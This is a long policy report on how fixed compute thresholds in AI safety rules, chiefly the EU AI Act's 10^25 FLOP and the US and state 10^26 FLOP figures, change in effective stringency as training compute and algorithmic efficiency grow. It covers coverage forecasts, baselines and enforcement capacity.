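# Measuring the effective stringency of AI safety requirements as capabilities grow

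## What makes a fixed safety requirement stricter or looser over time

Safety requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) oblige the companies that build AI models to take precautions, such as notifying a government before a large training run, testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft or, in some proposals, not building it at all. Few requirements apply to every model. Each has a *trigger*, the condition that brings the duty into force, and its drafters have to write that condition before they have seen most of the models it will cover. Models then improve, computing gets cheaper, and researchers learn to do more with less of it. As a result, even if its wording stays the same, a requirement can come to apply to many more developers than its drafters had in mind, to almost none, or to the wrong ones.

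The most common trigger in AI law is a *compute threshold*. Training a model adjusts its internal numbers using a large body of data, and *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 53,000 chips would take a week to perform 10^25 FLOP.

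A *capability threshold* applies when a model can do a specified thing, which the developer usually finds out by testing. For example, a company might promise to put certain safeguards in place before releasing a model that can guide a person without scientific training through making a biological weapon. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that sixteen companies committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies may define these thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors, as long as somebody can tell whether a model has crossed them.

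Regulators worry about harm, but training compute is linked to harm only indirectly, in three steps. More compute lowers a model's *pretraining loss*, its average error in predicting held-out text before any further training. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these links is tight, and Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy. They still defend it as a first filter, because a developer can calculate it before training starts and an outsider can check it without seeing the model's design. Capability tests measure something closer to risk, but they can be run only once the model exists, and a developer can game them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written at the request of the state's governor, treats any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured.

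### Wording and effect

The *effective stringency* of a requirement, as distinct from its wording, is how much it changes what developers must do or may build at a given date. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024), treat the terms of a rule as a proxy for its purpose. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely, but some people drive dangerously at 50 and others safely at 60. A rule is overinclusive when it covers conduct outside its purpose and underinclusive when it fails to cover conduct within its purpose.

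Technological change can make a rule ineffective even if its text stays the same. In 1992 the US Congress imposed royalties on digital home-recording equipment, expecting every house to have a digital tape recorder. The law's definition excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. Digital tape recorders never caught on, and a federal appeals court later held that the law did not cover an early MP3 player. According to Winter and Bullock, the statute was obsolete less than six years after its enactment.

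Economists call a constraint binding if removing it would change what the person under it does. The standard example, which appears in a macroeconomics textbook as Macmillan's *The Consumer's Optimum With a Borrowing Constraint*, is a consumer who may not borrow. The ban makes no difference if she wants to spend less than this year's income, but if she wants to spend more, she ends up spending exactly her income. Likewise, an AI safety requirement is binding if the developer would act differently without it.

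A list of regulated models can be a poor guide to how much a rule constrains developers. The European rule applies to a company that trains at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but hardly constrains it if the company would have run every required test anyway. If another company stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay under the threshold, the rule has shaped what that company built even though it imposes no duties on it. A rule that hardly constrains a company now may still be worth having, since the first company could be tempted to skip its tests next year, when a rival is close behind.

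The test is hard to apply because nobody observes the same developer both with and without the rule. Environmental economists have struggled with this problem for decades. Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, name four conceptual obstacles: multidimensionality, simultaneity, industrial composition and capital vintage. At least the first two apply directly to AI laws. Multidimensionality means that no single number describes a law, since it can be strict about security and lax about testing. Simultaneity arises because lawmakers choose thresholds based partly on the training runs they expect, while developers plan runs partly around the thresholds, so it is hard to tell which influenced the other. In practice, researchers have to use indirect measures.

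### Five measures

*Coverage* is the number or share of models or developers that meet the trigger. It can change quickly. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) puts the figure at over 200 by 2024. Coverage also depends heavily on how drafters define the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts accelerating counts above any fixed number of FLOP, but a roughly steady count above a *frontier-relative threshold*, which sits at a set distance from the largest training run to date and moves with it. (The *frontier* is the most capable models, or the largest training runs, at a given date.) Regulators need to know coverage to decide how many staff to hire, but it doesn't show whether the duties change anyone's conduct, and it leaves out dangerous models that fall below the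 threshold.

Dividing the compute of the largest current training run by a threshold also shows how strict the threshold is. Heim and Koessler sort thresholds into tiers, each a factor of ten wide. If the ratio is below 1, the threshold is above the frontier and no existing model meets it. A threshold with a ratio between 1 and 10 covers models at the frontier, and one with a ratio above 10 also covers models well behind it. In mid-2024, the ratio was below 1 for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and between 1 and 10 for a threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such trends, estimates that the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The ratios are therefore now at least 5 and 50, and both thresholds have dropped a tier. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year, a rate at which a fixed threshold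 drops one tier about every seventeen months.

The ratio depends on a single training run, possibly one whose size its developer has not disclosed, and on which compute is counted. *Post-training*, the training that follows pretraining, includes reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) and improves what a model can do without changing its pretraining loss. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still advised counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning then usually added about 1 percent to the total, and suggested that regulators could set the threshold at roughly a tenth of the level as a safety buffer. That advice is now outdated, and by January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) was citing pretraining compute as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong. *Hardware-Level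 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that compute used while a model answers can also improve its performance a great deal, and a count of training compute leaves this out.

A third measure is the capability reachable below the threshold. It rises with *algorithmic efficiency*: as methods improve, a given capability takes less training compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance p available from a compute budget b in year t as

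p = f_t(b), with f_{t+1}(b) > f_t(b).

If b equals the threshold, f_t(b) is the best performance a developer can get without triggering the rule. The inequality implies that a given level of performance costs less each year (the access effect) and that a given budget achieves more (the performance effect). For example, better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. For language models, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that record quantities of pretraining compute are still sufficient for frontier capability but less necessary than they were. Developers can also stay below the threshold through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one.

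Capability is closer to what a drafter cares about, but it is much harder to measure. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a direct measurement such as test loss, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world. Capabilities can appear abruptly even when performance improves smoothly. Capability tests also reach *saturation*, where models score so high that the test no longer separates them. A *capability index*, which combines many benchmarks into one score, stays useful for longer. The top score on one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, but nobody can tell from a 14-point rise how much closer a model has come to helping with a weapon.

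A fourth measure better suits requirements that restrict AI development itself. It divides the rate of progress possible under the limit by the unrestricted rate. A value of one means the limit does not slow progress, and zero means progress stops. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute that went into developing each. Half of them could still have been developed under a cap as low as the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019, or under a limit of eight H100 chips.

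Such a cap could cut algorithmic progress by more than half, even if it left half the innovations on Barnett's list untouched. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 (on a logarithmic scale, and partly by extrapolation) to two changes: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a rebalancing of model size against quantity of data. Both improve efficiency more in larger runs. If that is right, a cap could remove most of the benefit by keeping developers at scales where these two changes help little. A worse problem is that the measure divides by the unrestrained rate of progress, which nobody can observe once a limit is in force.

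The last measure is the expected harm that the threshold still allows, meaning the probability-weighted damage that models below it might do. The other measures are substitutes for this one, but it is also the least reliable. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes may span a very broad plausible range, with no clear place to draw a line. They recommend margins of safety and a comparison with a base case, which at least shifts the question from how dangerous a model is to how much danger it adds. Heim and Koessler would let risk estimates inform decisions about safeguards but not yet determine them.

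### A line at 10^25 FLOP, two years on

Suppose a legislature sets a compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time, which produced a model with the capability that worries the legislature. If algorithmic efficiency then improves by a factor of 3 each year and the largest runs grow by a factor of 4.5, then after t years training a model with that capability takes 10^25 / 3^t FLOP, and the largest run uses 10^25 × 4.5^t FLOP.

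| | At the start | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute needed for the original capability | 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Largest run | 10^25 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Largest run divided by threshold | 1 | about 20 |
| Effective compute of a run just under the line | 10^25 FLOP | 9 × 10^25 FLOP |

*Effective compute*, in the last row, is training compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency to make runs from different years comparable. Here it is the training compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the first year's methods.

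The growth rates are illustrative but plausible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of efficiency gains that come to roughly 3 to 4 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grow 4 to 6 times a year.

At first, the rule had one model at its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. After two years it covers every run from 10^25 up to 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP. It misses every run between 1.1 × 10^24 and 10^25, although with current methods those models are at least as capable as the one that prompted the law. Winter and Bullock predict that any well-specified compute threshold will become "both overinclusive and underinclusive" soon after it takes effect. The rule in this example is clearly underinclusive, but because every newly covered model is at least as capable as the original one, it is overinclusive only if its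 purpose was to reach a handful of leading developers or if the original capability has become less dangerous.

Training also becomes cheaper over time. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million, assuming a rather optimistic price, and report that the computation available per dollar doubles every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. After two years, a run of that size costs about $3.6 million, and matching the original run's capability costs about $400,000, which small companies can afford.

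The result also depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. At 60, the original capability would need only 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP after two years, or fifteen A100 chips running for a week. Lowering the threshold to match would then have no practical effect, because no regulator could monitor clusters of that size.

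### The choice of baseline

Whether the rule in the example has become stricter or looser depends on the *baseline*, the past level or rate of capability growth used to judge it.

The rule is now nine times looser relative to a fixed capability, and the legislature would have to lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to restore its original stringency. One proposal would make this adjustment automatic by stating the threshold in effective compute, for instance as 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency, much as economists state wages in the prices of a given year. Pistillo and colleagues object that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, since the result depends on the choice of performance metric. Heim and Koessler add that publishing the figure could expose a company's algorithmic advances to its rivals, and they advise regulators against using effective compute for now.

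Measured against the current frontier, the same rule has become about twenty times stricter, and its threshold should rise to 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise argues that compute thresholds in general should rise over time so that they affect only a small number of frontier systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* achieves a similar effect without a number to update, by defining frontier AI as systems that perform no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The two corrections to the example threshold move it in opposite directions, and the resulting thresholds differ by a factor of about 180.

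There is a decent argument for raising a threshold as the frontier advances. Pilz and colleagues point out that better methods help the biggest spenders as well as everyone else, so the biggest spenders still reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Overseeing a few companies therefore addresses the most severe risks, "at least for a time". But if efficiency improves 3 times a year, a developer with a ninth of the leader's compute reaches a given capability two years after the leader, and one with a hundredth reaches it in a little over four, even if neither budget grows. A threshold that has risen with the frontier in the meantime no longer applies to them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how others used the intervening years. Defenders might have used the leading models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models could exploit them, but Pilz and colleagues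 caution that in biology the attacker may keep the advantage regardless.

A third baseline is a past trend, which a regulator needs wherever a requirement concerns the pace of progress. Past trends are less certain than they look. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* observes that earlier estimates plot efficiency against time, although much of the gain may come from growing compute budgets. It also finds that progress looks steeper when measured by the single best model at each date than when measured by the trend in compute. The same year of progress could therefore be normal by the first measure but an acceleration by the second.

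The remaining baseline is society's ability to cope, and Heim and Koessler's reasons for moving a threshold depend largely on it. Their main reason for lowering the threshold is algorithmic efficiency. They treat the pace of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the threshold may need to fall, since a society that learns to manage a capability faces less risk from it, and models may prove more useful to defenders than to attackers. But they also allow that malicious actors may become more numerous or more able. A given capability would then become more dangerous, and the threshold would have to fall faster than efficiency gains alone imply. The upper limit therefore holds only if society does not become more vulnerable.

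Heim and Koessler give two further reasons for raising the threshold. First, a threshold set as a precaution, before anyone knew which models were dangerous, should rise as tests show that the models it covers are harmless. Second, efficiency gains and cheaper chips let startups and university groups reach the threshold, which makes the duties more burdensome and oversight more expensive. Efficiency gains are therefore an argument both for and against raising the threshold, whereas cheaper chips are only an argument for it, since they don't change how dangerous a given model is. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that regulators who raise a threshold because chips are cheaper accept more risk for society.

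A law can set a threshold and have a regulator update it, or tie the threshold to the largest training run so that it adjusts automatically. Heim and Koessler want a regulator to be able to intervene in either case. They recommend that the US government review its threshold at least every couple of months, though few agencies work that fast. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey that found US federal agencies were more likely to review a rule at all when they had a clear interval for doing so, such as at least once every set number of years.

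## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has put extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong to this category if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The underlying legal test compares a model with its rivals, so it becomes harder to meet as the frontier advances, but the compute threshold stays the same.

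### How a model comes into scope

*Article 51* of the Act places a model in the category if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", without describing any particular danger. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it intends to apply the test, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The Commission expects the level of capability that qualifies to shift as models improve and risks change.

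A company can't know before training how its model will compare with everyone else's, but it does know how much compute it has booked. Article 51 therefore presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 FLOP, counting post-training as well as pretraining. For most models, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggest estimating each phase of training as

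C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a much more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total number of operations before pretraining starts.

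The provider can then try to rebut the presumption. Its most promising argument is probably that the model is much less capable than the best models, with benchmark results or forecasts as evidence. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of complying with the duties. A provider that succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

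A model below 10^25 FLOP also belongs to the category from the moment it matches the most advanced models. But its provider doesn't have to notify anyone, because for now only the compute threshold and a related one for modified models trigger notification. The Commission would have to find the model itself. It could then designate the model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria such as capability evaluations, number of users and access to tools, which the Commission lists in a set of questions and answers. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

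All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. These duties begin with the pretraining run and last as long as the model is on the market. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the general paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

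### Forecasting coverage

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, an April 2025 paper by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts how many models will pass various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. It draws on Epoch AI's database of notable models, mainly 296 entries from 2017 to 2023. Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for AI and divided it up, rather than extrapolating the number of models directly.

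Kumar and Manning first estimated how fast total compute grows. The database implied 6.3-fold growth a year, and a separate analysis of chip supply and use implied 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a choice they acknowledge is subjective, and arrived at 4.1-fold. They then assumed that training released models would take 40 percent of this compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and to running models for users.

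The next step divides training compute among models of different sizes. On logarithmic scales, the share of a year's training compute spent on models of size m or smaller follows roughly a straight line, which amounts to

F(m) = (m/M)^k,

where M is the year's largest run and k lies between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest take 90 percent of the compute and the next tenfold band takes 9 percent. In 2023 the actual shares were 90 and 8.6 percent.

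Kumar and Manning calculated the size of each year's largest training run from its share of that year's training compute. GPT-3 accounted for 46 percent in 2020, and the largest model of 2022 for 15 percent. For future years, they sampled shares mostly between 5 and 50 percent and favoured low values, since they expected more companies to train at the frontier. Their program then filled each size band with models of random size until the band's compute ran out, and counted the models above each threshold. The table gives the median results of 1,000 runs of the program, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

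| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals, and the third counts only each year's new models. The 10^25 threshold adds 48 new models in 2028, about three times as many as the frontier-relative threshold. The running total still matters to a regulator because duties continue for as long as a model stays on the market.

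Kumar and Manning checked the method against data from 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90 percent interval. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to those same years. They warn that the totals are not counts of models subject to the Act. The database lowers the totals by omitting many less prominent models and raises them by including models that nobody sells in Europe. Some companies may also keep models off the market to avoid the rules. Erben and colleagues extrapolated the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models.

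### Counting actual models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was published a month after Kumar and Manning's projection. It combines the size of the largest training run, which it assumes will grow 4.6-fold a year, with the number of notable models (growing 18 percent a year) and the number close to the frontier (growing 11 percent). Its central projection is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, while Kumar and Manning project 24 at practically the same date. Both projections use the same database, so their agreement provides weaker support than agreement between independent projections would. Epoch AI's conservative and aggressive scenarios give about 10 and 80 models for the start of 2027, and 61 and 528 for 2030.

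Epoch AI also keeps a list of actual models, which includes 33 that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that probably used less but might have reached that threshold. The newest models on the list date from around the middle of 2025, so the count of 33 is consistent with Kumar and Manning's medians of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. Their median of 77 for the end of 2026 is still a forecast.

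Even the count of 33 is uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers a language model's compute from benchmark scores. In its tests on models whose compute is known, this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so an outsider relying on it would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold.

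This uncertainty also makes it hard to tell whether the rule changes what companies build. If developers were limiting their training runs to avoid the duties, models would bunch just below 10^25 FLOP. Outside estimates are too rough to show this, and the Commission receives no notifications from companies that stay below the threshold. Article 52 obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but that list can't show bunching either.

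### A threshold that follows the largest run

Kumar and Manning's alternative covers every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. A regulator could, for example, reset the threshold every three months. The median number of models covered stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, which would make staffing much easier to plan.

That stability follows largely from how they built the forecast. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run take 90 percent of the year's training compute. Suppose their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The average model in the band is then about 0.39 times the size of the largest. If the largest run takes 16 percent of the total, the middle of Kumar and Manning's assumed range, the band contains

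0.9 / (0.39 × 0.16) ≈ 14 models.

Total compute drops out of the calculation, so its growth rate doesn't affect the count. The count depends almost entirely on the largest run's share, which Kumar and Manning drew from the same distribution for every year from 2025 to 2028. The actual number of models in the band was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. These figures show no obvious trend, which supports the idea, but they vary much more than the medians.

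The line can also rise suddenly. Before February 2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list with a compute estimate was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put the line at 5.0 × 10^24. When xAI released Grok-3 that month, at 4.6 × 10^26, the line would have risen ninefold. Only six of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate reach the new line, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are not among them.

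None of those models became safer when xAI released Grok-3. The main drawback of a frontier-relative threshold is that a model drops out of scope when someone else trains a bigger one, even though it is as dangerous as before. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, even a model that set the record falls below the line after about a year and a half. A rule could keep the duties in place for models it already covers, but a new model with the same abilities would still be exempt.

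The Act's legal test has much the same weakness, because it defines danger by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, so a company that trains a model in 2028 could argue that the model is far behind the frontier, even if it is as capable as one that was subject to the full duties in 2025. Designation doesn't fully solve this problem, since Article 51 requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In practice, the fixed threshold gives some protection, because a trailing model above it stays in scope unless its provider successfully applies for release.

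Erben and colleagues raise three further problems with tying a threshold to the largest training run. Developers would find it harder to plan, leading companies could influence the threshold through what they disclose, and the threshold would not account for improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

### Changing the figure

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block but not rewrite. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for a change. Depending on the baseline, these two developments can call for opposite changes to the threshold. In its questions and answers, the Commission uses the current frontier as the baseline and says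 the threshold should continue to single out the most advanced models. It mentions changing the figure or adding further thresholds.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think the present figure covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and they want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Koessler, is also a co-author of this study. The Joint Research Centre published it as outside advice, and it does not represent the Commission's position. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that the increase would delay growth in the number of covered models by about two years. They expect 81 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, about as many as they expect above 10^25 at the end of 2026.

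One increase would therefore not be enough, so Erben and colleagues also propose reviews twice a year. Because frontier training compute doubles roughly every six months, the regulator would have to allow for that growth when setting each new threshold. They advise publishing the threshold's likely path in advance, because a training run takes two to six months and the rules could otherwise change partway through. For the longer term, they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could react to a sudden breakthrough but would leave developers less certain of the rules. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, since a lower one would cover many old models as well as the newly dangerous ones.

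Lawmakers left the threshold unchanged when they amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postpones and simplifies other parts of the Act, but its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, so the rules on systemic risk in between stay the same. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 operations.

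The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, adjusts the duties instead of the threshold. Its safety chapter allows a signatory to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already been through the full risk assessment. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the signatory must not foresee any new kind of risk or know of any difference that would make the new model more dangerous. The signatory may then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires.

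A rule that relieves a provider of some duties because a comparable model turned out to pose acceptable risk is better, at least in principle, than a frontier-relative threshold, which can relax duties simply because somebody else trained a larger model. The provider's model also stays in scope, so the provider must still report serious incidents. But the comparison is only as good as the original assessment and the benchmarks. The rule also favours established developers, because a signatory needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, and most companies have that only for their own models.

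### Wide coverage and a small office

From August 2025 until August 2026, the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The rules covered the same models as before, but providers that ignored them now risked large fines.

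The 36 people in Stan's title make up the unit responsible for evaluating advanced models. In a parliamentary reply quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave similar figures of more than 140 staff in the whole office and over 40 in the safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 people combined, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

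Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models, roughly two for each person in the safety unit. If the Commission fills all the new posts, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027, when the median forecast is 117 models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisors for general-purpose models by 2030.

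The ratio looks less alarming if one counts companies instead of models. Twelve developers trained the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them. A developer can use some of the same safeguards and procedures for all its models, so supervising its eighth model takes less work than supervising its first. The Act also leaves most of the testing to the companies. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

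Large fines can also make up for infrequent inspections. A company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. Even with only a one in twenty chance of being caught, its expected fine could reach €30 million, which is probably more than it would save by skipping its tests. Fines work best against violations that are easy to prove, such as failing to notify or hiding a serious incident. They work less well when a company has tested its model badly, for instance with prompts too weak to bring out a dangerous ability. To notice that, someone in the office has to read the report closely and perhaps repeat the test, so the number of qualified staff matters a great deal.

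The Digital Omnibus adds to the same office's work by making it the sole supervisor of many AI products that companies build on their own models, and of AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The amended Act provides for the office to have "adequate resources", but subject to the normal budget procedure.

Wider coverage can therefore make the rule less strict for the most capable models. With 77 models in scope, each gets about a third of the attention it would get if there were 24, the number Kumar and Manning expect above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. Raising the threshold to 10^26 could make the duties more demanding in practice for the leading developers, but developers of the other 53 models would lose their safety duties for those models unless the Commission designated them one by one. Keeping the threshold at 10^25 and concentrating inspections on the most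 capable models would avoid this loss, because developers of the other models would still have to assess risks and report incidents.

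## The American threshold of 10^26 operations

The usual compute threshold in the United States is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. President Biden introduced it in an executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order fifteen months later. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have all written the same number into law. Training methods have improved a great deal in the three years since Biden's order, so developers can now build much more capable models below the threshold than they could then. The size of that gain is uncertain because published estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ by a factor of twenty.

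### From an executive order to state law

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations to the federal government, along with their security measures and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Pistillo and colleagues estimated that this threshold was about five times the compute used for GPT-4, and they knew of no model above it. The order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. It set no financial threshold, and it required the Secretary of Commerce to update the compute thresholds regularly. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order.

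California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have gone further by requiring safety tests, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The first version relied mainly on the 10^26 threshold. A later version covered a new model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million. A state body could have updated the compute thresholds, one for initial training and one for fine-tuning, but the bill fixed the $100 million figure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

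Dean Ball, a policy analyst, points out in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that a cost condition effectively raises the compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If the computation available per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the same sum buys about twice as much two years later, but the largest training runs grow about 25-fold in that time. The condition would therefore have protected small companies from the effect of cheaper chips without keeping the number of covered models steady.

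The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Commerce Department published in January 2025, would have required companies to get a licence before sending abroad the weights, or parameters, of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule had no financial condition. It exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. As open models improved, the second exemption would have raised the threshold without an amendment. The department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

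California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is in force. The law has two tiers (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Any developer that trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

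The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 used a different test, which combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from such a model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's two tiers, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. Illinois uses the same two figures as California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of the duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

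None of the three state laws kept the federal order's lower threshold for biological models. They apply only to foundation models, which they define as trained on broad data and designed for general output, so a specialised biology model is probably exempt whatever its size. Pistillo and colleagues describe how researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to find toxic molecules. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. A practical reason for omitting the lower threshold is that regulators would struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological, but adjusting the 10^26 figure would not bring these specialised models under the laws.

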